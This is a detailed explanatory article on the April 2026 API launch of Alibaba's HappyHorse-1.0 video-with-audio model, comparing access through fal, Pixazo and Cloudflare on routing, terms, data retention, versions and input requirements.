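# The HappyHorse-1.0 API launch on fal, Pixazo and Cloudflare in April 2026

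## The model and the April 2026 launch

HappyHorse-1.0 is an AI model that generates short video clips with sound. The Chinese technology company Alibaba developed it, and outside developers could first build it into their own software in the last days of April 2026. It can generate a clip of 3 to 15 seconds, at up to 1080p, from a written description of a scene. It can also animate a still picture, copy the look of a person or product from reference images, or edit an existing clip by following written instructions.

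Alibaba has not published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so developers cannot run their own copy and must send their requests to a machine that somebody else controls. In mid-April fal (2026), a San Francisco company that sells access to AI models for images, video and sound, reported that the HappyHorse team had promised an open-source release. By the launch fal had changed its account and confirmed in *HappyHorse-1.0 The Top Ranked AI Video Model* (2026) that the model is closed source and that nobody will be able to license it.

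### Calling a video model through an API

An API (application programming interface) lets one program request a service from another, in this case generating a video. The developer's program sends a message over the internet with the prompt, settings such as length and resolution, and a secret key that identifies the account to bill. The message goes to an address called an endpoint, and each kind of job has its own. In fal's sample code, the endpoint is `alibaba/happy-horse/text-to-video`, the prompt describes a woman in a red coat on a wet city street at night, and the settings specify five seconds of widescreen video at 1080p. The API returns a link to the finished file.

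A text-to-video job typically takes one to five minutes, according to Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse text-to-video API reference* (2026), so the program first receives a job number and then checks repeatedly until the clip is ready.

Anyone can do the same thing by hand in fal's playground, a web page with a prompt box and a button. The API is for generating clips automatically. For example, a shop's software could use it to turn every new product photograph into a short advertisement.

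A provider is a company through which developers call the model. Some providers host a model on their own machines and others pass each request on to its maker, but the developer's code looks much the same either way. Besides fal, the outside providers for HappyHorse include Cloudflare, best known for its network that speeds up and protects websites, and Pixazo, a design platform owned by the software company Appy Pie. Alibaba also sells access itself through its cloud-computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, which runs a service for calling AI models called Bailian in China and Model Studio elsewhere.

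### The reported design

HappyHorse-1.0 is usually described as a single 40-layer Transformer with 15 billion parameters that produces picture and sound together. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. A Transformer is the kind of neural network behind most of today's language models. It works on tokens, small units of data that may represent a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a short stretch of sound. Each layer recalculates every token using the others, a process known as self-attention.

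fal's explainer of mid-April has the fullest account of how the layers divide the work. The first four and the last four reportedly deal with each medium separately, converting text, images, video and audio into the network's internal form and back out again. The 32 layers in between use the same parameters for all of them. Everything sits in one long sequence of tokens, and the network has no cross-attention, the mechanism that designers use to carry information between separate branches, for instance from a branch for sound to a branch for pictures. With a single branch there is nothing to connect.

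The older way to make a clip with sound is to generate a silent video with one model, then use a second model to generate a soundtrack that fits the finished frames. By then the picture can no longer change. If a door swings shut in a smeared way, the second model has to estimate when the bang should come. Speech is harder because the shape of a mouth has to match the syllable, and a silent clip of a talking person has no syllables to match. A developer who adds a voice later usually needs another step to redraw the mouth.

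In a joint design, the tokens for the mouth and the tokens for the voice pass through the same layers at the same time, so the model can adjust each to match the other before either is finished. This makes good lip-sync easier to learn but doesn't guarantee it.

In its launch press release, fal (2026) describes the process as "a single forward pass", which could be misread to mean that the network runs only once per clip. The explainer also mentions a technique that cuts the model's "denoising" to eight steps. Video models of this type start from random noise and remove it in stages, running the network once for each stage. If the eight-step figure is correct, the network runs about eight times per clip, and "single pass" can only mean that the same runs produce both picture and sound.

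The numbers circulate as the developers' own, but their origin is uncertain. On its product page, fal credits them to "the team's own sites" and adds that nobody has independently verified them. The company was more cautious in the explainer, where it said it had found the claims on several websites but could not tell which was the original or whether the development team ran any of them. On 10 April the team denied running any such sites in a post on X, which ForkLog's *Alibaba's Happy Horse tops video generator rankings* (2026) reproduces: "No official website yet — anything you've seen out there isn't us."

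The 15 billion figure is therefore poorly supported. It seems to come from websites with no known connection to Alibaba, and fal left it out of the press release. The 40-layer figure has slightly better support, since fal stated it outright in the release while presenting itself as Alibaba's official partner. fal may have got the number from Alibaba by then, or it may have copied it from its own earlier pages. The claim that a 1080p clip takes about 38 seconds to generate has the same uncertain origin.

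The claim that the model generates sound is much better supported, because the model had been competing in a public ranking for video with audio since the first half of April. The ranking can't show how the sound is made, and a good two-stage system could enter it too. These details matter little to someone writing code against the API, because no request setting depends on the number of layers or parameters.

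### From an anonymous entry to Alibaba's acknowledgement

HappyHorse-1.0 first appeared publicly around 7 April 2026, with no developer named, on the Video Arena of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Visitors see two unlabelled clips made from the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the site uses these choices to rate each model. HappyHorse immediately ranked first for silent clips made from text and for those made from an image.

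When an unknown model reached the top of the table, people in China began guessing who had made it. Ding, in *Alibaba claims viral Happy Horse AI model in latest breakthrough*, reported for Bloomberg that many people in the AI and investment worlds suspected Alibaba, and that its shares rose by as much as 8% on the Wednesday of that week, two days before the company said anything. Alibaba was not an obvious candidate, because its existing video models, branded Wan, ranked some 20 places lower on the same list. HappyHorse had also pushed Seedance 2.0, the much-praised model from Alibaba's rival ByteDance, into second place.

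fal cites Pony Alpha as a recent precedent for this kind of anonymous trial. The mystery model appeared earlier in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service for calling many different AI models, and after weeks of speculation turned out to be GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Entering a model anonymously lets a company collect votes that aren't influenced by its name. The company also loses little if the model does badly, because it never has to admit making it.

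Alibaba acknowledged on Friday 10 April that HappyHorse was its model. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the innovation unit of Alibaba Token Hub had developed it, that it was still in beta testing, and that API access would follow "in the near future". TechNode's *Alibaba confirms HappyHorse belongs to its ATH unit* (2026) and the team's post on X have the same date. The 10th is a better date than the 9th, which fal gives on its product page, most likely because a statement made on Friday morning in China reaches California on Thursday evening.

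According to TechNode, Alibaba set up Alibaba Token Hub (ATH) in March under its chief executive, Eddie Wu, to bring together several AI teams, including the Qwen language model team and the research group Tongyi Lab. HappyHorse was one of the first prominent projects to carry ATH's name.

fal's press release is more specific about who did the work. It names the Taotian Future Life Lab, within ATH, and as its leader Zhang Di, who had been a vice president at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and the technical architect of Kling, Kuaishou's own video generator, before he returned to Alibaba in late 2025. Taotian is Alibaba's domestic shopping business. The two accounts are compatible, but the Bloomberg and TechNode reports of Alibaba's statement go no further than the innovation unit, and among the questions and answers on its product page fal still calls the story about the lab unverified.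 That passage may simply be left over from before the launch, as the same page elsewhere treats Alibaba's ownership as settled.

### The opening days

Alibaba announced its launch schedule on Monday 20 April, ten days after the acknowledgement. It would open API testing on Bailian to invited enterprise clients on 27 April and release the model commercially in May, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba to open AI video model HappyHorse for testing on Apr 27* (2026). Competition was a major reason for the timing. ByteDance had opened the Seedance 2.0 API worldwide the week before, and in March OpenAI had announced that it would shut down its video model, Sora, which left customers looking for a replacement.

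The test seems to have begun on schedule. Genra (2026) wrote in *Alibaba HappyHorse 1.0 API Is Live* on 28 April that it had started the day before. Genra sells its own video tool and gets some details about Alibaba wrong, so it is not an ideal source, but Alibaba Cloud's technical documentation fits the same timetable. Its text-to-video reference, last revised on 26 April, already listed working addresses for Singapore and Beijing.

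On 27 April, people without an invitation could also get access through a third party. fal had announced that it would go live at 9 p.m. Pacific time on 26 April, which was midnight on the US east coast and about noon on 27 April in China. This explains why fal's own pages sometimes give one date and sometimes the other. The press release went out on the evening of 27 April in California, about 22 hours after the announced opening. In it, fal calls itself "among the first official API providers" and offers immediate access to developers and companies.

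Genra adds that fal opened before the official announcement on Bailian. It may have, by a few hours, but Genra gives no hour for Bailian, and the two openings fall on the same day in China time. The last-updated date on fal's explainer, 17 April, is more telling. If that date is right and the explainer already included the opening time, fal knew the launch date three days before Alibaba made it public, as one would expect of a partner with an agreement.

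fal was not alone for long, if it was alone at all. Genra, writing on 28 April, names two more resellers, Atlas Cloud and APIYI, that had listed the model on the same day or very nearly. The product page itself, Atlas Cloud's *HappyHorse-1.0 Text-to-video*, has no date. Neither has WaveSpeedAI's *Alibaba Happyhorse 1.0 Text To Video*, the documentation of another reseller, complete with prices and sample code, so WaveSpeedAI's starting day remains unknown.

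There is less evidence about Cloudflare's launch. *HappyHorse 1.0 I2V*, Cloudflare's documentation for generating video from an image, shows that the company offers the model but gives no start date. The page is labeled "Proxied", which suggests that Cloudflare passes requests to Alibaba instead of running the model itself.

Pixazo (2026) announced its version on 29 April, in a press release that describes the launch as happening that day. The product may have been available earlier, since fal's press release came most of a day after its launch. By the announced dates, fal launched about two days before Pixazo, though the real gap may have been smaller. Cloudflare could have launched before, between or after them.

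Alibaba appears to have kept to its plan for a commercial release in May, though the evidence is not conclusive. The best evidence is an X post dated 18 May, in which Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced that "HappyHorse is now on Model Studio," invited readers to start building that day and offered 20% off for a limited time. The discount implies a price, and the open invitation suggests that access was no longer limited to a test for selected clients. However, the post does not use the word "commercial" or mention the end of testing.

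Eight days later the company had an obvious chance to say so but didn't. Alibaba Cloud's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released* (2026), a long list of news from its conference in Singapore, mentions HappyHorse only as the tool for a short-film competition with the design platform Picsart. The model was probably on general sale by then and no longer news. Alibaba released its successor, HappyHorse 1.1, on 22 June, according to *阿里巴巴发布视频生成模型HappyHorse 1.1* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

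## Choosing between fal, Pixazo and Cloudflare

The three providers sell access to the same model, and all of them very probably forward requests to Alibaba. They therefore differ more in their accounts, contracts and file handling than in the videos they return.

### What each company does

fal's main business is running AI models for other companies' software. It hosts many models itself, lets customers deploy their own, and uses Amazon's cloud division as its preferred cloud provider, according to VentureBeat's *AWS nabs white hot gen AI media creation startup fal*. It also sells some models that other companies host.

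Cloudflare offers HappyHorse through AI Gateway, which forwards requests to outside companies and adds logs, spending limits and a single bill. Its separate Workers AI service runs open models on Cloudflare's own machines. On 16 April, Cloudflare (2026) announced that developers could call more than 70 models from over a dozen companies through the gateway, and named Alibaba Cloud among the suppliers it was adding.

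Pixazo began with design tools and now also resells other companies' image and video models through an API of its own.

### Where a request goes

Cloudflare's route is the clearest of the three. Cloudflare labelled HappyHorse "Proxied" in late April, but its later page, *HappyHorse 1.0 T2V*, labels it "Third-party". This looks like new wording for the same route, since Cloudflare also labels models from Google and OpenAI "Third-party". The sample responses on the later page include a `keySource` field with the value `BYOK` ("bring your own key"), Cloudflare's term for a key that the customer holds with the outside company. An Alibaba key would be no use if Cloudflare ran the model itself.

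Pixazo appears to pass video-editing jobs to Alibaba Cloud. The best evidence is a note in Pixazo's *Happy Horse 1.0 API*, which says the source clip must be at a public web address because "DashScope downloads it directly". DashScope is Alibaba Cloud's interface for calling its models. The same notes mention a response marked `SUCCEEDED`, although Pixazo marks finished jobs `COMPLETED`, so somebody probably copied the notes from Alibaba's manual. Only the editing instructions name DashScope, but Pixazo is unlikely to use a different source for other kinds of job.

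Pixazo's finished clips come from an address ending in `r2.dev`, which belongs to Cloudflare's storage service, R2. Any company can rent storage there, so the address doesn't mean that Pixazo gets the model through Cloudflare.

fal has published conflicting signs. On its model page fal gives the provider as "fal.ai", and in the launch press release fal credits its "lightning inference speed" to modern infrastructure, as if it ran the model. But the launch-time page for one of the endpoints, fal's *alibaba/happy-horse/reference-to-video*, has a "Partner" badge. In its answers to common questions, fal explains that its partners host the models marked "Partner API" and manage their availability. fal had given much the same definition before the launch, and added that it could not guarantee that such models would be available.

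The badge is better evidence than the provider line, which may only name the seller. The badge also fits fal's *API Services* terms, in which fal commits to identifying the models it reaches through another company's API. So fal very probably forwards requests too. This isn't certain, because the badge reads "Partner" rather than "Partner API" and fal does not name the host.

If all three services depend on Alibaba, a failure there would stop them all, so a second account with one of the others would give little protection. Cloudflare's gateway can switch to another supplier when one goes down, but this helps only if the other supplier doesn't rely on Alibaba too. Cloudflare's data centres in 330 cities are not much of an advantage either, because they can save only milliseconds on a request, while a HappyHorse clip takes minutes.

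The picture should not depend on the provider if the prompt and settings are the same. Waiting times can differ because each company manages its own queue. A new fal account can have two requests in progress at once, and buying more credits raises that limit, up to 40.

None of the three providers specifies in its HappyHorse documentation which Alibaba region processes requests. Alibaba's documentation listed API endpoints in Singapore and Beijing at launch, so a company that must keep its data in one country needs to ask the provider which region it uses.

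### Terms of access

All three take payment in advance. fal and Cloudflare sell credits, and Pixazo deducts each job from a prepaid wallet. Under fal's *Terms of Service* (2026), credits expire after 365 days and are normally non-refundable. Cloudflare's *Unified Billing* adds a 5% fee when a customer buys credits.

Cloudflare was harder to use at launch because, on 16 April, it offered outside models only to code running on Workers, its service for hosting customers' programs. It promised access from other environments "in the coming weeks", and its later HappyHorse page includes an example that works from any computer.

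| | fal | Pixazo | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Account, adults only | Account with a prepaid wallet | Account with AI Gateway and prepaid credits |
| API key | fal key; not needed in the playground | Pixazo subscription key | Cloudflare token, with the option of the customer's own supplier key |
| Free credit | Occasional promotional credits | $5 on first payment | None in the billing terms |
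| Minimums | No minimum spend or subscription | No figure in the API documentation | No figure in the billing terms |
| Enterprise contracts | Through the sales team, with invoices and negotiated prices | None in the API documentation | None specific to HappyHorse |
| Regional limits | Closed to residents and nationals of countries under US embargo | None in the API documentation | None specific to HappyHorse |
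| Commercial rights | "Full commercial rights" to outputs, but no warranty | Permitted, according to an unreliable blog post | Subject to Alibaba Cloud's terms |
| Governing licence | fal's terms under California law, plus any terms from the model's host | Pixazo's API terms, according to the same post | Link to Alibaba Cloud's legal pages |
| Data retention | Request data for 90 days, media for at least 7 | No period in the API documentation | "Zero data retention", with exceptions |

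fal's age rule also applies to the people who use a customer's product. A developer could not build a video app for schoolchildren on it, even if the school held the account. Customers must also keep the API behind their own server and may not expose it directly to users.

For larger buyers, fal's *Enterprise Hub* lists SOC 2 (an audit standard for how companies protect customers' data), single sign-on, private deployments and 24/7 priority support. A private deployment of HappyHorse is unlikely because the model is closed.

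Cloudflare's licence link leads to the legal section of Alibaba Cloud's help site, not to a licence written for this model. The customer has to work out which documents there apply.

### What "full commercial rights" covers

fal's promise of full commercial rights appears in both the press release and the model page. Before the launch, fal had defined its "Commercial use" badge as meaning that it has the rights it needs to offer a model for commercial use, even if the model is not open source. On this basis a shop can put a generated clip in a paid advertisement.

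The contract offers much less protection than the phrase suggests. fal does not warrant that a clip is original, that it avoids infringing anyone else's rights, or that the customer gains any intellectual property in it. If the shop's advertisement featured a character very like one from a famous film, the studio could still sue the shop. fal limits its own liability to the greater of $50 and what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

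fal's *Acceptable Use Policy* also requires users to obey the terms of any third party whose product they use. fal's terms forbid using the outputs of such products to train or improve a competing one. The current terms date from 8 September 2026, so the wording at launch may have been different.

### What a retention promise covers

An intermediary can control what happens on its own servers, but what happens on Alibaba's servers depends on the agreement between the two companies, which the customer normally cannot see.

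Cloudflare's page for HappyHorse had no retention line in late April, but the later one includes "Zero data retention: Yes". In its billing documentation, Cloudflare describes this as a setting that sends requests to supplier endpoints that don't keep prompts or responses. The customer has to turn it on, and it has several gaps:

- It covers only requests that Cloudflare makes with its own credentials. A customer who supplies an Alibaba key is outside it, and that is the kind of request in the HappyHorse page's own sample responses.
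- It does not affect the gateway's logs, which have a separate setting.
- If a supplier doesn't support zero retention, the gateway sends the request under the ordinary arrangement instead of refusing it.

The "Yes" therefore probably means zero retention is available for HappyHorse, not that every request gets it. A customer with confidential material should turn on the setting, turn off the logs, avoid using a separate Alibaba key, and ask Cloudflare to confirm that Alibaba's endpoint supports zero retention.

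fal can keep copies in more places. Shortly after the launch, it kept the text and settings of each request for 30 days by default, and it now keeps them for 90. A developer can prevent this by adding the header `X-Fal-Store-IO: 0` to the request. The header doesn't affect the video itself, which stays on fal's file servers for at least seven days unless the developer sets another period. By default, anyone with the link can watch the video.

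Deleting a request through fal's API removes the finished video but not the files the customer uploaded. If a developer animates a photograph of an employee and then deletes the request, the photograph remains until the developer deletes it separately or it expires. Neither deletion removes the logs of whoever deployed the model, presumably Alibaba.

fal offers zero retention only by arrangement with its sales team. Its terms state plainly that when a model runs behind another company's API, the customer's content goes to that company. fal promises not to train on customers' content and extends the restriction to outside APIs, except those marked "Pending Enterprise Ready". fal's security and data-protection obligations don't apply to those either. Customers can check the status before sending anything, because fal includes a field in its model listing that reads either `ready` or `pending`.

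According to fal's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company and its suppliers store personal information in the United States and other countries. Pixazo's API documentation gives no retention period for prompts or finished files, so its customers would have to get one in writing.

### Claims of official status

fal describes itself as "an official API partner" on its launch page and as "among the first official API providers" in the press release. The release quotes an unnamed fal spokesperson and nobody from Alibaba. Its closing company description uses almost the same phrase for fal's record with major model releases in general, so the wording is partly standard marketing.

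fal probably does have an agreement with Alibaba all the same. It seems to have known the launch date before the public did, and it was confident enough to correct the widespread belief that the model would be open source. But the claim is not one of exclusivity. Cloudflare had named Alibaba Cloud as a supplier 11 days before the launch, which is a similar claim in plainer language. Pixazo's API documentation credits the model to Alibaba without mentioning a partnership, and Pixazo may simply be a paying customer that resells what it buys.

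Official status would matter most to a developer if Alibaba began cutting off unauthorised resellers. It would not guarantee continued service, because fal reserves the right to block any third party's product on its platform at any time.

### Whether Alibaba released the weights

With the weights, a company could run HappyHorse on its own machines, keep its material in-house and go on using the model after Alibaba withdrew it. Several early reports said this would be possible. Atlas Cloud's *HappyHorse-1.0 Takes First Place, API Coming Soon*, which uses ranking data from 13 April, reported that the weights were already on the code-sharing site GitHub with no commercial restrictions, and discussed which graphics cards could run them.

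However, the article is not good evidence. In it, Atlas Cloud also wrote that the model was "set to be" open source and warned that most of the supposed official websites were fake. It dated the announcement of the open release to 9 April, one day before the HappyHorse team denied having any official website, so the announcement may well have come from an impostor.

fal, which declared the model closed at launch, sells access and so benefits if nobody can download it. But Atlas Cloud is a seller too and had no similar reason to exaggerate the model's openness. The stronger argument is that no verifiable release has followed. Hedra, a later reseller, still advertises the model as "open-weight", yet it charges by the second and links to neither the weights nor a licence. It may have repeated the April reports without checking.

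The available evidence therefore favours fal's account, and Alibaba does not appear to have released the weights. Anyone who finds a supposed copy can check whether the account belongs to Alibaba, whether there is a licence, and how large the files are. If the model has 15 billion parameters, as reported, the weights would take up about 30 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so a repository of a few megabytes can only contain code or a web page.

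### Pixazo's description of a different product

In a blog post announcing a 30% discount, Pixazo describes HappyHorse 1.0 as a model for "stylized" still images, but links to the API page for Alibaba's video model. Pixazo advertises images at up to 4K in PNG, JPG and WebP formats for $0.020 per request, or $0.014 with the discount. It says a 1024 by 1024 pixel image takes about four seconds, and it recommends other models for photorealism.

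Pixazo's API documentation contradicts the post on nearly every technical point. It describes the output as an MP4 video of 3 to 15 seconds at 720p or 1080p, priced by the second. The post recommends a cheap draft mode and a setting called `aspect_ratio`, but the documented setting is `ratio` and there is no draft mode. The post also says that the same prompt and seed (the number that sets the model's random starting point) always give the same image, while the documentation warns that the same seed may give a different result.

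The documentation is clearly right, since it agrees with fal's and Cloudflare's. The post may be adapted from an older announcement for an image model, with details added by someone who hadn't tried HappyHorse. The mistake could be expensive, because one second of video at fal's 720p rate costs ten times Pixazo's discounted price per supposed image.

A buyer can catch this sort of error in a few minutes by checking the example response in the API documentation. Pixazo's example lists the file type as `video/mp4`, which no still-image model would produce. The buyer can also check the unit of price or another provider's page for the same model. If doubts remain, a three-second request at 720p will settle them for little money, and the charge will show how the provider actually bills.

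Pixazo's assurance that customers may use the outputs commercially also comes from this post, so a buyer should check Pixazo's API terms or confirm with the company before relying on it.

### Which provider suits which developer

fal is the best choice for most developers starting from nothing. It has a playground for trying prompts, ready-made code for Python and JavaScript, and the most explicit statement of commercial rights. Larger companies can negotiate a contract there, though they should check the model's enterprise status before sending confidential material.

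Cloudflare makes the most sense for a team that already runs its software on Workers, or that uses several companies' models and wants one bill. Cloudflare can limit spending for each model or user. Its zero-retention option is easier to get than fal's if the team pays through Cloudflare and manages the logs itself.

Pixazo is reasonable for an existing customer or a small test, where the $5 credit pays for a meaningful share of the work. It is harder to recommend for a product with paying users until the company gives written answers about rights and retention.

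A business with strict rules on personal data may do better to skip all three and buy from Alibaba Cloud directly. Alibaba would still receive the material, but one fewer company would hold copies, and the business would have one fewer contract to check.

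## Choosing a version and preparing the inputs

HappyHorse-1.0 comes in four versions, and each accepts different inputs. The launch announcements disagree about which four they are.

### Whether a lip-sync version exists

On 27 April, fal listed text-to-video, image-to-video, reference-to-video and video editing versions. In its press release of 29 April, Pixazo listed text-to-video, image-to-video, video-to-video and lip-sync versions. It recommended the lip-sync version for virtual presenters and for adapting videos to other languages.

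Pixazo's own documentation supports fal's list. Pixazo's *HappyHorse 1.0 API*, from early May, has full instructions for reference-to-video, which the press release omits, and none for a lip-sync version. "Video-to-video" is Pixazo's other name for video editing. Alibaba Cloud documents the same four versions as fal, with a separate reference for each. Lip-sync is probably a feature of the model that the press release mistakenly lists as a separate product.

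The model lip-syncs by generating picture and sound together, so it generates the voice as well as the mouth movements. fal claims lip-sync in seven languages: English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, German and French.

A company that has already recorded an actor's voice needs to send in the recording and get back a video of a face speaking it. No HappyHorse endpoint documented by fal, Pixazo or Cloudflare accepts a voice track. The only sound setting is in video editing, and it controls whether the source clip keeps its own audio. Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse video editing API reference* (2026) lists only a video and reference images as permitted files, so the restriction probably comes from Alibaba, not the resellers.

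Another reseller, Segmind, does list such an input. Its *HappyHorse 1.0 API* has an optional `audio_url` setting for lip-sync, which takes an MP3 or WAV file of 3 to 30 seconds. Segmind may add its own lip-sync step, or it may have copied the setting from another model. Copying is plausible because Alibaba Cloud offers an `audio_url` input for its Wan video models from version 2.5. A developer can check by sending a recording of an unusual sentence and listening for it in the result.

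Dubbing a clip first and then sending it to video editing is unlikely to work either. fal says that editing preserves the source clip's motion, so the lips would probably still match the original words.

It is also uncertain how well the model speaks lines written into the prompt. Carriere warns in *Happy Horse Prompting Guide*, written for the video tool Arcads, that the model "doesn't lip-sync actors to a script". This may only mean that the model can't follow a supplied recording, but the warning fits poorly with fal's claim. Anyone who needs exact wording should test the model in the language concerned before relying on it.

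### Which provider offers which version

| Version | fal | Pixazo | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image-to-video | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference-to-video | Yes | Yes | No page found |
| Video editing | Yes | Yes | No page found |

Cloudflare later documented reference-to-video for the successor model, HappyHorse 1.1. Developers who need reference images or editing with version 1.0 can instead use fal, Pixazo or Alibaba Cloud itself.

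### Settings the versions share

| | Text-to-video | Image-to-video | Reference-to-video | Video editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Required | Optional | Required | Required |
| Files | None | 1 image | 1 to 9 images | 1 clip and up to 5 images |
| Resolution | 720P or 1080P | 720P or 1080P | 720P or 1080P | 720P or 1080P |
| Length | 3 to 15 seconds | 3 to 15 seconds | 3 to 15 seconds | Same as the source, up to 15 seconds |
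| Shape | 16:9, 9:16, 1:1, 4:3 or 3:4 | Same as the image | 16:9, 9:16, 1:1, 4:3 or 3:4 | Same as the source |
| Sound | Generated | Generated | Generated | Chosen by the model, or the original |

Pixazo, fal and Alibaba Cloud all default to a five-second 16:9 clip at 1080P, the higher and more expensive resolution. Cloudflare's pages give no defaults, so it is safer for its customers to set the resolution, aspect ratio and length themselves. Clip lengths are in whole seconds.

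fal calls the aspect ratio setting `aspect_ratio` and writes the resolution as `1080p`, while Pixazo and Cloudflare use `ratio` and `1080P`. Someone who switches between fal and either of the others has to change both, even though the model is the same.

According to Alibaba Cloud's launch documentation, the model adds a "HappyHorse" watermark to the lower-right corner of the video unless the developer sets `watermark` to `false`. Pixazo had the same default in early May, but by June its *Happy Horse API* had the watermark off by default. Cloudflare offers the setting but doesn't document its default, and fal doesn't offer it. The safest way to avoid the watermark is to send `false` wherever the field exists and check the corner of the first clip.

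fal adds a safety check on the prompt, the files and the finished video. It is on by default. In a later version of its text-to-video reference, fal's *Happy Horse*, only accounts with special authorisation can turn it off.

None of the providers documents a way to turn off the sound. A developer who wants a silent clip has to remove the audio track afterwards.

### Text-to-video

Text-to-video is for scenes that don't have to match any existing person, place or product. It needs only a prompt and can't accept a picture. If a developer describes the same woman in two requests, the model will probably generate two different women, so a series with a recurring character needs reference-to-video.

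Text-to-video is the easiest version to start with because it needs no input files. Cloudflare's vertical example of a dog running through tall grass consists of a prompt and three settings: a duration of six seconds, an aspect ratio of 9:16 and a resolution of 1080P.

### Image-to-video

Image-to-video animates one still picture, which becomes the first frame of the clip. It suits a product photograph, a portrait or a drawing that should look right from the first moment. The request can't include a last frame, so only the prompt can influence how the clip ends.

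The clip takes its aspect ratio from the input picture. The model scales the frame so that its total pixel count is close to that of the chosen resolution, according to Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse image-to-video (first frame) API reference* (2026). A widescreen 1080P frame measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about 2.07 million, so a square picture should produce a clip of roughly 1,440 by 1,440.

fal lists the five standard shapes on its image-to-video page, but the endpoint has no setting to choose between them. The only way to get a vertical clip is to supply a vertical picture.

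The picture has to meet several conditions:

- Its width and height must each be at least 300 pixels.
- Its proportions must be between 1:2.5 and 2.5:1. A website banner of 3,000 by 1,000 pixels is too wide.
- The file can be no larger than 10 MB.
- It should be a JPEG, PNG or WebP file. fal also accepts BMP, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't list BMP for first frames.

fal's model page gives a minimum of 400 pixels on the shortest side, although its launch-time technical reference for the same endpoint, fal's *Happy Horse*, gives 300. Pixazo and Alibaba Cloud also give 300. The higher figure is the minimum for reference-to-video, so fal probably copied it from there. The difference has little practical importance, because a picture that small would need enlarging nearly fivefold for a square 1080P clip and would look soft.

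iPhone photos are often in HEIC format. The upload box in fal's playground accepts HEIC, but the API's list of formats doesn't include it, so an automated system should convert these photos to JPEG first.

The prompt is optional. Pixazo advises developers to "describe motion, not the subject", because the source picture already shows the subject. In *How to Use HappyHorse 1.0 API*, Evan-dong (2026) gives the same advice and adds that the model carries over blur and other defects from the picture. Evan-dong also recommends clips of about five seconds, because shorter ones stay more stable. The article promotes a reseller called EvoLink and includes no test results, but these tips take little effort to follow.

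Only Cloudflare lists a `negative_prompt` field, which normally describes what to keep out of the clip. Alibaba Cloud's reference doesn't include this field, so setting it on Cloudflare may have no effect.

### Reference-to-video

Reference-to-video puts people or objects from supplied pictures into a new scene. The model redraws each subject from whatever angle the scene requires, so the picture itself doesn't have to appear as a frame of the clip. For example, a shoe photographed on a white background can appear on a runner's foot.

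A request can include one to nine images. The prompt refers to them as `character1`, `character2` and so on, in the order the request lists them. A character can be an object as well as a person. In the example in Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse reference-to-video API reference* (2026), `character1` is a woman in a red dress, `character2` is her folding fan and `character3` is her earrings. If the developer reorders the images without updating the prompt, the names will refer to the wrong images.

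Pixazo requires at least as many images as the highest character number in the prompt, so a prompt that mentions `character3` needs three. fal's sample code breaks this rule by asking for a dance battle between `character1` and `character2` with only one image. fal doesn't explain whether such a request fails or the model generates the second dancer without a reference image. Code that builds prompts automatically should check that there are enough images before sending a request.

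Each image must be at least 400 pixels on its shortest side and no larger than 10 MB. Alibaba Cloud recommends 720P or better and warns that small, blurry or heavily compressed images make the result worse. The documentation lists no aspect ratio limits for these images and doesn't explain how to supply several views of one person when each image gets its own name.

The model redraws the subject, so small details such as the lettering on a package are more likely to change than in image-to-video. However, the developer can choose any of the five aspect ratios without cropping the pictures.

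### Video editing

fal divides video edits into global edits, which change the whole picture, and local edits, which change one part of it. Making a street scene wintry is a global edit, and replacing a coffee cup with a glass of wine is a local one. In both cases the model is meant to keep the original composition and movement.

The developer can add up to five images to show what the new elements should look like. Prompts for fal's *Happy Horse Video Edit* refer to them as `@Image1` to `@Image5`, while Pixazo's prompts use ordinary words such as "image 1". Pixazo's longest example uses all five images to change a sweater, an object on a table, the wall art, the floor and the curtains.

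The source must be an MP4 or MOV file, preferably with H.264 compression. It can last 3 to 60 seconds and be up to 100 MB, and it needs more than 8 frames per second. The providers and Alibaba Cloud disagree about its dimensions:

| | fal and Pixazo | Alibaba Cloud at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter side | At least 320 pixels | At least 360 pixels |
| Longer side | At most 2,160 pixels | No stated limit |
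| Proportions | 1:2.5 to 2.5:1 | 1:8 to 8:1 |

A developer can avoid the question by meeting the stricter limit in each row. Ordinary 1080p footage qualifies, but a 4K clip is usually 3,840 pixels wide and needs to be scaled down first.

The model accepts a 60-second video but processes only the first 15 seconds. If the developer wants to edit a moment 40 seconds in, the result won't include it, so they should cut out the relevant passage before sending it.

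The `audio_setting` parameter controls sound and has two values. With `auto`, the default, the model determines whether to generate new sound. With `origin`, the clip keeps its existing soundtrack, which suits interviews and licensed music. Alibaba Cloud's launch reference doesn't mention this setting, but fal and Pixazo document it identically, so Alibaba probably supported it at launch without documenting it.

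### How long a prompt can be

| | Text-to-video | Image-to-video | Reference-to-video | Video editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fal | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Pixazo | 5,000, or 2,500 in Chinese | 5,000, or 2,500 in Chinese | 5,000, or 2,500 in Chinese | 5,000, or 2,500 in Chinese |
| Cloudflare | 2,500 | No stated limit | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud at launch | 2,500 | 5,000, or 2,500 in Chinese | 2,500 | 2,500 |

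The prompt limits are in characters. Alibaba Cloud revised its image-to-video reference on 27 April, a day after the other three, and only that one gives the higher limit. Alibaba may have been raising the limit, in which case Pixazo's documentation reflects the newer rule and fal's the older one. A prompt of up to 2,500 characters is within all of these limits.

Alibaba Cloud and Pixazo cut off prompt text beyond the 2,500-character limit instead of rejecting the request. The job still runs, so the developer may not notice that the last instructions are missing. Prompts should rarely exceed the limit, because 2,500 characters is about 400 English words, far more than the model seems to use well.

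### Writing the prompt

fal's *Happy Horse Prompting Guide* (2026), based on a couple of hundred test prompts, gives the most detailed advice. Its main recommendation is a prompt of about twenty words covering a subject, an action, a setting and one camera or lighting cue. fal compared prompts of three lengths for the same street scene, and the one of about twenty words looked best. With six words, the person's walk was generic and the camera wandered. With about 200 words of clothing, lens and lighting details, the walk became flat and unnatural.

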